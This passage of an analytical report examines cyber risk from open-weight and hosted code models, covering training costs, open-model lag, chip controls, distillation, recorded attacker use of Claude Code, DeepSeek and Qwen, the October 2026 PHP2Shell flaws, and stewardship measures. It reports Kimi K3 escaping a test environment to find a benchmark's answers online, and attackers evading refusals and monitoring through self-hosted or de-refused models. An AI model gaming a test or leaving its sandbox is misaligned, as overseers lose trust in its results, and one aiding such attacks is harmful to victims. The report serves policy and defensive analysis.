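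The evidence for pretraining isn't strong either. Ho found estimates of progress with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Most of these estimates compare released models, and many of the models' developers did not disclose their compute. Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to track one level of capability for long. Ho also notes that one of his own papers was criticized for treating every laboratory as equally good at training. Correcting that assumption could make the paper's estimate of progress up to nine times slower.

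Ho's range spans most of the gap between two other estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a capability with less compute than any model before them, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed, and finds only a 1.6-fold improvement a year. Much of the gap probably comes from better data, which only MIRI's estimate includes.

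| What falls | Yearly fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of using the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Price of reaching a given score, another estimate | 5-fold to 10-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
| Quality-adjusted price across the market | About 2-fold | Zhu |
| Training compute to catch up with a given capability | 60-fold | MIRI |
| Training compute for a given capability, best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
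| Training compute with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | Gundlach |

The access effect depends on how fast training costs fall. In the earlier example, a group with $50,000 would wait 3.3 years for a $100 million capability if costs fell tenfold a year. At the slow end of Ho's range, the wait would be 11 years, and at the fast end just under two. If better data accounts for much of the fall, a group that knows the latest training methods but lacks good data would wait longer.

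### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

Most attackers can download a model with a given capability before they can afford to train one, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a better guide than training cost to when attackers will get that capability. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

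To estimate the lag, AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It compared the models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The tasks ranged from problems for people with no security background to problems for experts, and models had five attempts at each. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

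GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the networks it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. Even the upper end of AISI's range therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro was. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

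In October, Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. They used a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score, and checked when the best closed models had reached GLM-5.3's score.

The two estimates overlap, so they may not disagree. They also measure different models at different times. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models released by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat them. A later estimate has to account for those jumps, so it could show an open-weight model further behind even if that model had improved quickly.

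The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on cyber tasks and one from six months earlier on general ability. Epoch AI found the reverse, with an average lag of four months in general ability and a longer one in cybersecurity. The evidence therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are consistently further behind on hacking than on other work.

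Public benchmarks may make open models' lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. Developers can more easily train for tests they can see. But people who test an open-weight model privately may use a provider that runs a degraded version, which would make the lag look too long.

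A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open-weight model is. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven.

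### Chip controls as a test of the barrier

Chip controls help show how much compute matters because they limit the compute available to developers who already know how to train good models. If those developers fall behind, knowing the training methods was not enough to keep up.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed several times. In January 2026, the government began to consider some exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that exporters already needed licences to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026). Chinese developers could still rent chips in other countries.

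A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned customers.

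The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

That is far more than anyone needs to adapt a small model. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could finish Peng and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter conversion in about an hour, or pretrain a model like Qwen3 4B in about a month. The rule targets companies that train large models and barely affects small groups.

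The new restrictions are expected to slow those companies considerably. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but one of the people said the restrictions could delay its release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

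These are forecasts from unnamed people about a rule that is only weeks old, and Moonshot may not lose all its access. Chips also get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Still, the reports suggest that compute remains a serious barrier to pretraining, even for well-funded companies with skilled staff.

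Z.ai's response also shows the limits of that barrier. With GLM-5.5 running late, it brought out GLM-5.4, which starts from a 750-billion-parameter model that already existed. According to Z.ai, changes to the design allow GLM-5.4 to perform as well as models three or four times larger. If that is true, a developer that cannot get enough chips to pretrain a new model can still improve one it already has.

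The rule affects attackers mostly indirectly. It could delay the next open-weight models from China, which would give defenders more time, but it cannot affect models that people have already downloaded. It might also make computing slightly cheaper for others. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres looked for US customers to replace Chinese ones, though the timing does not prove that the rule caused the fall.

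The November rule also removed a control on exporting certain AI model weights. The previous administration had created the control in January 2025, and the current one had declined to enforce it. US export policy now relies much more on limiting chips than on limiting weights.

### Distillation as a way around the barrier

Distillation lets a weaker model learn from a stronger one's finished answers instead of discovering how to produce them through compute-intensive trial and error. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute needed to train the original. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the original, which has to happen before distillation.

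The Qwen Team could use the probabilities its larger models assigned to each token because it owned those models. A developer who distils a competitor's hosted model usually sees only the text of its answers, and may have to break the provider's terms to collect enough of them. The barrier to building a capable model this way therefore depends on access to the stronger model as well as on compute.

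US companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 200 billion. That is less than 1% of the text Z.ai used to begin training GLM-5, so it could not replace pretraining. But it is plenty for post-training, and more than twice what Peng and colleagues used for a conversion.

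Researchers at Graphistry, a company that makes software for investigating security data, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The allegation is hard to judge from outside. Two models may behave alike because one learned from the other or because both learned from the same public text, some of which other models wrote. Anthropic has better evidence, since it can see the traffic on its own service, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

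The effects of blocking distillation provide some independent support. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced stricter systems to detect and block it. One of the people who spoke about Z.ai said these safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. Z.ai did not immediately respond to that report either. The company had planned to release the model in November, and the new chip rule took effect only on the 19th, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

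DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that losing all access to distillation would widen their lag behind the leading US models from 3–6 months to 9 months. The estimate is internal and became public second-hand, but DeepSeek has little reason to exaggerate its dependence on competitors. If it is about right, distillation saves the company roughly three to six months, and most of its ability comes from other sources.

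Blocking works only where a provider controls the stronger model. Someone who wants to improve a small code model can download a large open-weight one, or rent access to it from any company that hosts it, and train on its outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot prevent this. Their safeguards may slow the companies that produce the best open-weight models, but they do little to stop a small group from training on the outputs of models those companies have already released.

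## Recorded misuse: which models attackers use

Cheaper training methods directly help only attackers who fine-tune a model or train their own. The attackers in the six cases below, drawn from 2025 and 2026 threat reports, used hosted tools or existing open-weight models. None of them is known to have trained or fine-tuned a model.

| Case | Model or tool | Source of the model | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
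| Phishing websites, 2025 | Lovable | Hosted account | Fraudulent links sent to more than 5,000 organisations |
| LameHug malware, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Open weights, reached through a hosted service | Malware emailed to Ukrainian government bodies |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Claude Code | Hosted accounts | About 30 targets, a few of them breached |
| VoidLink malware, December 2025 | TRAE SOLO | Paid subscription | Working malware |
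| Attacks directed through Telegram, 2026 | DeepSeek | Open weights, also sold as a hosted service | AI-run attacks failed, manual ones stole data |
| Espionage in Asia, 2026 | DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Code | Open weights and a commercial tool | Attackers held victims' source code |

### Attacks with hosted tools

Lovable builds websites from descriptions in ordinary language. In August 2025, the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were using it to make fraudulent sites. Proofpoint was finding tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in emails each month. In one campaign, a Lovable page asked visitors to solve a simple sum and then sent them to a fake Microsoft login page. An older phishing kit could have done this too, but Lovable let people build and host such pages without knowing how to program.

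Anthropic's September 2025 case involved more skilled attackers. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* describes how China-linked hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 30 organisations in North America, Europe and Asia, partly to automate developing attack code. Anthropic said a small number of the attacks succeeded. It discovered the campaign because it could see the accounts' activity, and it could then ban them.

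Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for controlling Linux servers. Files that the developer exposed by mistake showed that one person had built it with TRAE SOLO, a paid coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The researchers had first thought a coordinated team built it. The developer set the design and reviewed the results, while the AI agent wrote more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week.

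Check Point Research compares this with 30 weeks of work for three teams. That figure appears to come from a development plan the agent wrote, so it is a weak baseline. The developer also had deep security knowledge, and Check Point Research names no victims. Even so, VoidLink is the best evidence here that a code model can greatly increase one skilled attacker's output.

Less skilled attackers can also get a lot of help from models. Lawfare describes one who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave Claude only vague instructions. Claude looked for exposed services, wrote the attack code and collected the data. Lawfare argues that the same attacker could now do this with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine, which is plausible, although this attacker chose hosted models.

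### Attacks with open-weight models

The malicious program LameHug sent descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight code model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and ran the commands that came back. It collected information about the computer and copied documents to send to the attackers. In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that someone posing as a ministry official had emailed LameHug to government bodies. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28, but did not report what the attackers had stolen.

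LameHug used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers did not have to download it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 64 gigabytes, far too much to send with an email. Malware that uses a model this large has to contact a server, and defenders can look for that traffic. Hugging Face could cut off access, but an attacker could avoid that risk by running the model on a private server. Attackers whose malware depends on a closed model cannot do this. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some malware families, while running, called Google's Gemini to generate source code for particular tasks.

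In a case from July 2026, an attacker gave an open-weight model much more independence. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed DeepSeek through Telegram messages. DeepSeek looked for vulnerable targets, found tools for attacking them and launched attacks without human help. According to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), these attacks failed because they could not get past the targets' login requirements. The attacker's manual attacks, which used conventional methods, did steal data and run commands on victims' systems.

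OECD also reports that Western AI platforms had refused to help with the offensive tasks. The attacker could still turn to other models. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells hosted access, so we cannot tell from the model's name alone whether the attacker ran it privately. In either case, the attacker had no need to train a model.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt exposed a China-linked espionage campaign that combined DeepSeek-v4-pro with Claude Code. Deepwatch, another security company, says DeepSeek handled the reasoning while Claude Code carried out commands. Deepwatch also reports attacks on government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and preparations for phishing against US government bodies.

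The attackers left a directory open to the internet. According to Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026), the directory's contents included victims' source code, attack scripts, logs and cloned login pages. The victims' source code is evidence of real damage. The cloned pages are a deceptive use of code, but their presence in the directory does not prove that a model made them. It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic could have seen, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can work with other companies' models.

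### Whether attackers train their own models

Criminals have considered fine-tuning. In early 2026, Check Point Research found people of all skill levels on criminal forums exploring self-hosted models, hoping to avoid refusals, account bans and loss of privacy. Some installed versions that others had already fine-tuned to stop refusing. These users benefited indirectly from cheap training done by others, as the theory of falling costs allows.

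Few attackers went as far as training their own models. Check Point Research describes forum references to LoRA fine-tuning as "aspirational rather than operational". Forum members estimated that a private, unrestricted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train, and warned that it would still make many things up. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

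Hosted models offered a cheap alternative. Check Point Research cites tests by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. In those tests, leading hosted models consistently wrote attack code that compiled, for about $0.03 per vulnerability, while locally run models often produced broken code. At $0.03 each, $5,000 would pay for about 167,000 attempts. Code that compiles may still fail as an attack, but someone who can use hosted models at that price would gain little from a modest cut in training costs.

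Other evidence from the criminal market fits this account. The fraud-prevention vendor Transmit Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, although people also mention products they don't use. Transmit Security adds that Google found some supposedly custom criminal models to be wrappers that pass requests to commercial AI services.

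Xanthorox appeared to be an exception. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites it as a specialised model built for cyberattacks and designed to run on private machines. Google later investigated it and found that it relied on commercial services, including Gemini. Sellers have a reason to advertise a custom model, since customers could buy ordinary hosted access themselves.

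Much of this evidence predates the strongest open-weight models. Check Point Research studied forums in January and February 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that month that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. He also said much of the AI-generated malware and attack code researchers had seen in use wasn't very good. Better open-weight models may have made private use more attractive, but they also give attackers less reason to train models.

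### How much an absence of cases proves

None of these sources documents an attacker who relied on a cheaper training method. This is weak evidence that no attacker has done so, because researchers are much less likely to learn about misuse of privately run models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can report only what they see on their own services, and De Gregorio notes that people who run a model privately can disable any watermark in its output and keep their activity unrecorded.

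Suppose attackers use private models in a share s of all cases. Researchers identify the model in a fraction d_p of those cases and in a fraction d_h of cases that involve hosted models. Private models then make up this share of the recorded cases:

s × d_p / (s × d_p + (1 − s) × d_h)

Misuse of private models could be common but look rare in the record if researchers identify those models less often than hosted ones. To illustrate with invented detection rates, if half of all misuse involved private models, and researchers identified the model in 1% of those cases and 20% of the hosted ones, private models would account for only about 5% of recorded cases. A random sample of six recorded cases would have about a 75% chance of including no private models.

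An attacker's use of cheaper training would be even harder to detect. Malware may contain traces of the model that wrote it, such as a distinctive comment or the address of a hosted service, but it will not normally reveal the model's training method. Researchers would probably need the attacker's files, which they obtained for VoidLink only because its developer made a mistake.

Forum discussions fill part of this gap, since they show what people want to do and why they give up. They suggest that fine-tuning was uncommon among ordinary criminals in early 2026, but they tell us less about experts and state groups. Check Point says that skilled attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums and that the use of AI to develop malware is "almost certainly underestimated". The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if the threat seems large, but VoidLink supports its point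 that it can be hard to tell from malware how it was made.

### The October 2026 disclosures

In October 2026, developers disclosed critical flaws in so much widely used software that some people called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites; GitLab, where developers store and manage code; and musl, a basic library for Linux systems.

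The two PHP flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a website's server. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another company, Wiz, independently found both. Silcock reports that Wiz also used a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Both models are hosted, so these discoveries are weak evidence about open-weight models and no evidence about cheaper training. A security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's maintainers set it aside because nobody could see how to exploit it, but AI later helped turn it into a working attack.

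Attackers were exploiting the flaws in PHP by 17 October, four days before the official fix, according to an Amazon report cited in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Details also leaked. The PHP Foundation says that Calif let out a video of the attack and that the software company Chainguard published fixes hours early. These leaks seem to have come after the first attacks, so they cannot explain them.

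The first attackers may have heard about the flaw privately or found it themselves. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard says his company found the same flaw in one night with a frontier model and a basic instruction to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. He already knew something was coming in PHP, which made the search easier. The timing of the attacks does not show whether the attackers used models, or which ones.

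The GitLab flaw dated back to 2014 and let attackers run code without logging in, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026). *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an attempted attack on the server of Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system. Alpine's developers rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the vulnerable part was in Ruby, the language GitLab is largely written in.

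The evidence of damage from PHP2Shell is firmer. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers compromised 24 firewalls in attacks on targets in four countries and breached a network linked to the US government. A compromised firewall can give attackers lasting access to the network behind it, so the full harm may take months to emerge.

Many of the most visible disruptions were precautions. Dowling reports that 32 UK government services went offline, mostly so that staff could install the fix. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts while it waited for the fix. The Internet Archive also went offline briefly, but its staff had seen real attacks. People lost time and money in these outages even where no attacker got in, but counting the outages as successful attacks would greatly exaggerate the damage.

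### Acceleration or a step change

Shortly before these disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued that even an open release of Claude Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He thought attacks would have increased but society would have coped. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for over a month without causing obvious upheaval. Figures in a Donweb post, *GLM-5.3*, support the comparison. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

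Victims may take more than a month to notice a break-in, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately. Lambert's evidence therefore counts against an immediate and widespread disaster, but not against a large rise in intrusions that nobody has yet traced. There is also no agreed measure of either outcome. CrowdStrike saw attacks by adversaries who used AI rise by 89% in 2025, before these models existed, so another large rise in 2026 could be a continuation of that trend.

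In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier argument but is nervous about it, and notes that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He expects an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software, and now doubts that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe, but still thinks that talk of an "actual disaster" went too far.

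In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that the main obstacle for attackers who used the best hosted models was the record they left. Even if they created fake accounts and got past refusals, the provider's logs could later expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long, independent tasks.

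Saxe says GLM-5.2 can run on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Renting them would cost about $580 a day even at the $3 an hour per processor assumed earlier for the less powerful H100. The rental company would know its customer but would not normally read the model's output. A criminal group could afford this, and Saxe expects an underground market in access to such models. Check Point Research had already seen people offer to use their own machines to generate forbidden material for others, although earlier criminal AI services mostly failed to deliver what they promised.

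The recorded cases give Saxe's argument some support. Attackers on forums want privacy, and DeepSeek appears in two of the 2026 campaigns. But attackers also value convenience and reliability. In the Telegram case, the attacker had a capable open-weight model but succeeded only by working manually, and the operators of the Asian campaign kept using a commercial tool.

Fasano and colleagues also consider the danger large, judging that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. They infer this mainly from laboratory tests, whereas Lambert was asking about harm that had already happened, so both could be right. Mowshowitz thinks October could have gone much worse and compares it to the Year 2000 computer problem, which people averted by repairing systems in time. On that view, the damage was limited partly because of the defenders'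 work, so it does not prove that the threat was small.

Lambert and Saxe disagree less about what to do. Lambert thinks open-weight models help balance attack and defence, and the Hugging Face breach supports his view. Fortune (2026) reports that the security team turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards had prevented a leading US model from helping. In October, the Internet Archive used both kinds of model. Claude wrote fixes for the Archive's older versions of PHP, and locally run models simulated attacks on them.

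Saxe also wants defenders to have better AI, including closed models such as Mythos, even if some attackers get access too. In June, he argued that defenders were fixing flaws found by AI much faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. The attacks on PHP that began four days before the fix are a counterexample, although defenders had found the flaws and begun preparing repairs.

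## Stewardship practice: what it covers and where it stops

Anthropic could trace the September 2025 espionage campaign and ban the accounts behind it because it ran the model on its own servers. Such tracing and banning is one form of the model stewardship that Peng and colleagues recommend in place of release restrictions, though they do not list the practices they mean. For a code model, stewardship can cover at least eight practices, some of which stop working once a developer publishes the weights.

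| Practice | Who carries it out | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, sometimes with a government institute | The results, but no further chance to hold the model back |
| Documentation | The developer, then anyone who shares a modified version | The original text, which later versions may omit |
| Data filtering | The developer | Gaps in what the model learned, until someone trains it on similar material |
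| Refusal training | The developer | The refusals, until someone trains them away |
| Licence terms | The developer writes them and users must comply | A legal duty, but no way to detect breaches |
| Monitoring | Whoever hosts the model | Nothing on private machines |
| Account bans | Whoever hosts the model | Nothing on private machines |
| Incident response | The host and the developer | Warnings and new versions, but no repair of existing copies |

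Testing is most useful while the developer can still withhold the model. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Testing alone does not restrict a model, so its value depends on what the developer does with a bad result.

Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate from its weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the two agencies tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Account holders may therefore get less ability from the stronger closed models than the agencies measured, while anyone who downloads K3 gets all of its measured ability.

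Filtering malware out of training data mainly protects honest programmers from running infected code. BigCode, the project that released the StarCoder code models, ran an antivirus program over its training dataset and marked 142 files as harmful. It warned developers about those files and advised them to scan the data again, since researchers may identify some malware only later. A developer who wants to prevent misuse has to go further and remove material about how attacks work, even if that material is harmless in itself.

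A host can also check code while the model is writing it. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion model writes code over repeated passes. At selected passes, a program analyser checks the unfinished code and marks any vulnerable parts, which the model then rewrites. On a benchmark that requires code to be both correct and secure, this raised the success rate from 12.0% to 34.3%. The check requires no retraining, so a host could add it to a converted model fairly easily, but a private user can just as easily leave it out. It also helps only people who want secure code, since malware can be free of the flaws that the analyser looks for.

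It is unclear how strongly monitoring deters attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects it to keep them from relying heavily on closed models, but several attackers in the recorded cases used hosted tools anyway.

Incident response changes most when a model's weights are public. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could train its later models differently, but it could not correct copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

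### How the NeurIPS checklist treats training methods

The NeurIPS checklist has separate questions on broader impacts and safeguards. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) reprints both with the organisers' guidelines. For broader impacts, authors state whether they discuss the positive and negative effects of their work on society, and should explain any answer other than yes. They should consider harm from technology when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it.

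Authors who find a danger can also suggest remedies. The organisers' examples include gated release, defences published alongside attacks, and ways to monitor misuse. They also list "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML", which is close to what Peng and colleagues name as the source of the risk. The organisers presumably meant it as a remedy for other harms, such as unequal access to AI.

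The safeguards question covers only data and models with a high risk of misuse. The organisers give pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, and suggest usage rules, limits on access or safety filters as safeguards. Researchers who release only a training method can therefore accurately answer "not applicable", as Peng and colleagues did.

The organisers expect more openness about methods than about models in answers to the checklist's question on reproducibility. A paper whose main contribution is a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it, but researchers whose main contribution is a new model may limit access to it, for example to registered users. Peng and colleagues could have kept every checkpoint private and still met this standard. They would have found it much harder to justify withholding λ, the setting on which the benefit of alignment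 depended. A rule that restricted training methods would therefore conflict with the publishing standards of a leading conference.

Dan's answers show that the safeguards question does little to separate low-risk work from riskier work. FindStatBench is a set of 2,329 tasks in which a model writes a short Python function from a mathematical description. Dan answers that safeguards do not apply because the work releases no model weights or sensitive scraped media. Peng and colleagues give nearly the same answer for a method that makes new code models cheaper to build. Both answers fit the guidelines, but the benchmark has almost no connection with misuse, while the training method arguably has some.

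The two papers differ more on broader impacts. Dan says developers might overfit their models to the benchmark, the hidden tests might leak, and there are limits on redistributing the data. These problems could make the benchmark less useful, but they are hardly the kind of harm the organisers describe, such as disinformation, surveillance or unfair decisions. Peng and colleagues name a harm to other people, but they do not say who would cause it, how far cheaper conversion would help them, or which safeguards a deployer should use. Neither paper is nearly as thorough as Chen and colleagues' 2021 hazard analysis of Codex.

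Neither statement gives much evidence that writing it changed what the researchers did. Peng and colleagues do write that any future checkpoint should come with a safeguards statement, so outsiders can later check whether it does. Someone could follow up such promises across many papers and compare the resulting releases with those of groups that made none. Any difference, though, might arise because groups that make the promise are more cautious anyway.

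### The OpenRAIL licence and its enforcement

BigCode released StarCoder under the OpenRAIL-M licence. People can use, modify and share the model for free, including commercially, as long as they avoid a list of harmful uses. Because of this list, OpenRAIL-M does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of an open-source licence.

One rule bans using the model to create or spread malware, or any other content meant to harm electronic systems. BigCode added this rule to an older licence from BigScience, an earlier language model project. Users also may not deceive others by impersonating people, spread false information to harm others, or publish generated code without saying that a machine wrote it. BigCode acknowledges that these rules do not cover every harmful use.

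BigCode's malware rule depends on intent, because it uses a definition from NIST, the US standards agency, that BigCode understands to include an intent to harm. A security tester who writes attack code for a client would therefore probably not break the rule, which makes it better suited to cybersecurity than a blanket refusal. But anyone enforcing the rule would have to prove intent after the event, which is hard.

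Converting StarCoder into a diffusion model would almost certainly count as a modification under the licence. BigCode's definition includes fine-tuned and quantized versions, models distilled from StarCoder, and models trained on data that StarCoder generated. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the use restrictions and document the new model at least as well as the original. BigCode's interim licence, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, required modified versions to carry at least the same restrictions. The later licence also accepts similar restrictions that serve the same purpose, so that companies can fit the terms into their existing contracts, but this leaves more room to argue about whether a modified version complies.

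The licence's terms cover even someone who converts the model in private, but they would be hard to enforce. BigCode explains that the model has no built-in mechanism for restricting its use. The project would have to learn that someone had used StarCoder to write malware, identify the person and bring a claim in a court with jurisdiction. Users must accept the licence before they can get the model, but someone who receives a copy from a friend or a file-sharing site may never see the terms.

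The malware rule also adds little to the criminal law, since someone willing to risk prison for a ransomware attack is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract. The terms matter more to companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, and in countries whose laws do not cover a particular harmful use. They could also give a hosting company grounds to cut off a customer. Most of these cases involve someone deploying a model openly.

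BigScience's licence required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model, but BigCode dropped this requirement. Keeping it might have helped with incident response, because a developer who fixed a weakness could at least have obliged law-abiding users to update.

The use restrictions do not apply to BigCode's source code, which the project released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Much like Peng and colleagues, BigCode therefore restricted how people may use the model but not the methods behind it.

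### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot tried to build some protection into the model's weights. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data used after pretraining and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

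Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems too generous, because somebody chose to include the security tasks, even if they were meant for defensive work.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. The test required working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and Moonshot counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Constantin gives the scores:

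| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The real effect may be somewhat larger, because allowing three attempts can hide a drop in reliability. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, p, the share of tasks solved would be

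1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5% would then correspond to p ≈ 0.54, and a score of 81.0% to p ≈ 0.43. At the lower score, an attacker would need about 28% more attempts per success, a modest burden for someone who can test attacks in private. This is a rough estimate because real tasks vary in difficulty.

The comparison also offers some evidence on how much of a model's hacking ability comes from practising security tasks and how much from learning to program well, which was unclear from Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3. Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security data. This suggests that general training supplied much of it, although the filter may have missed some material, and the model kept whatever K3 had already learned in pretraining. To remove the rest, a developer might have to give up much of the coding skill users want.

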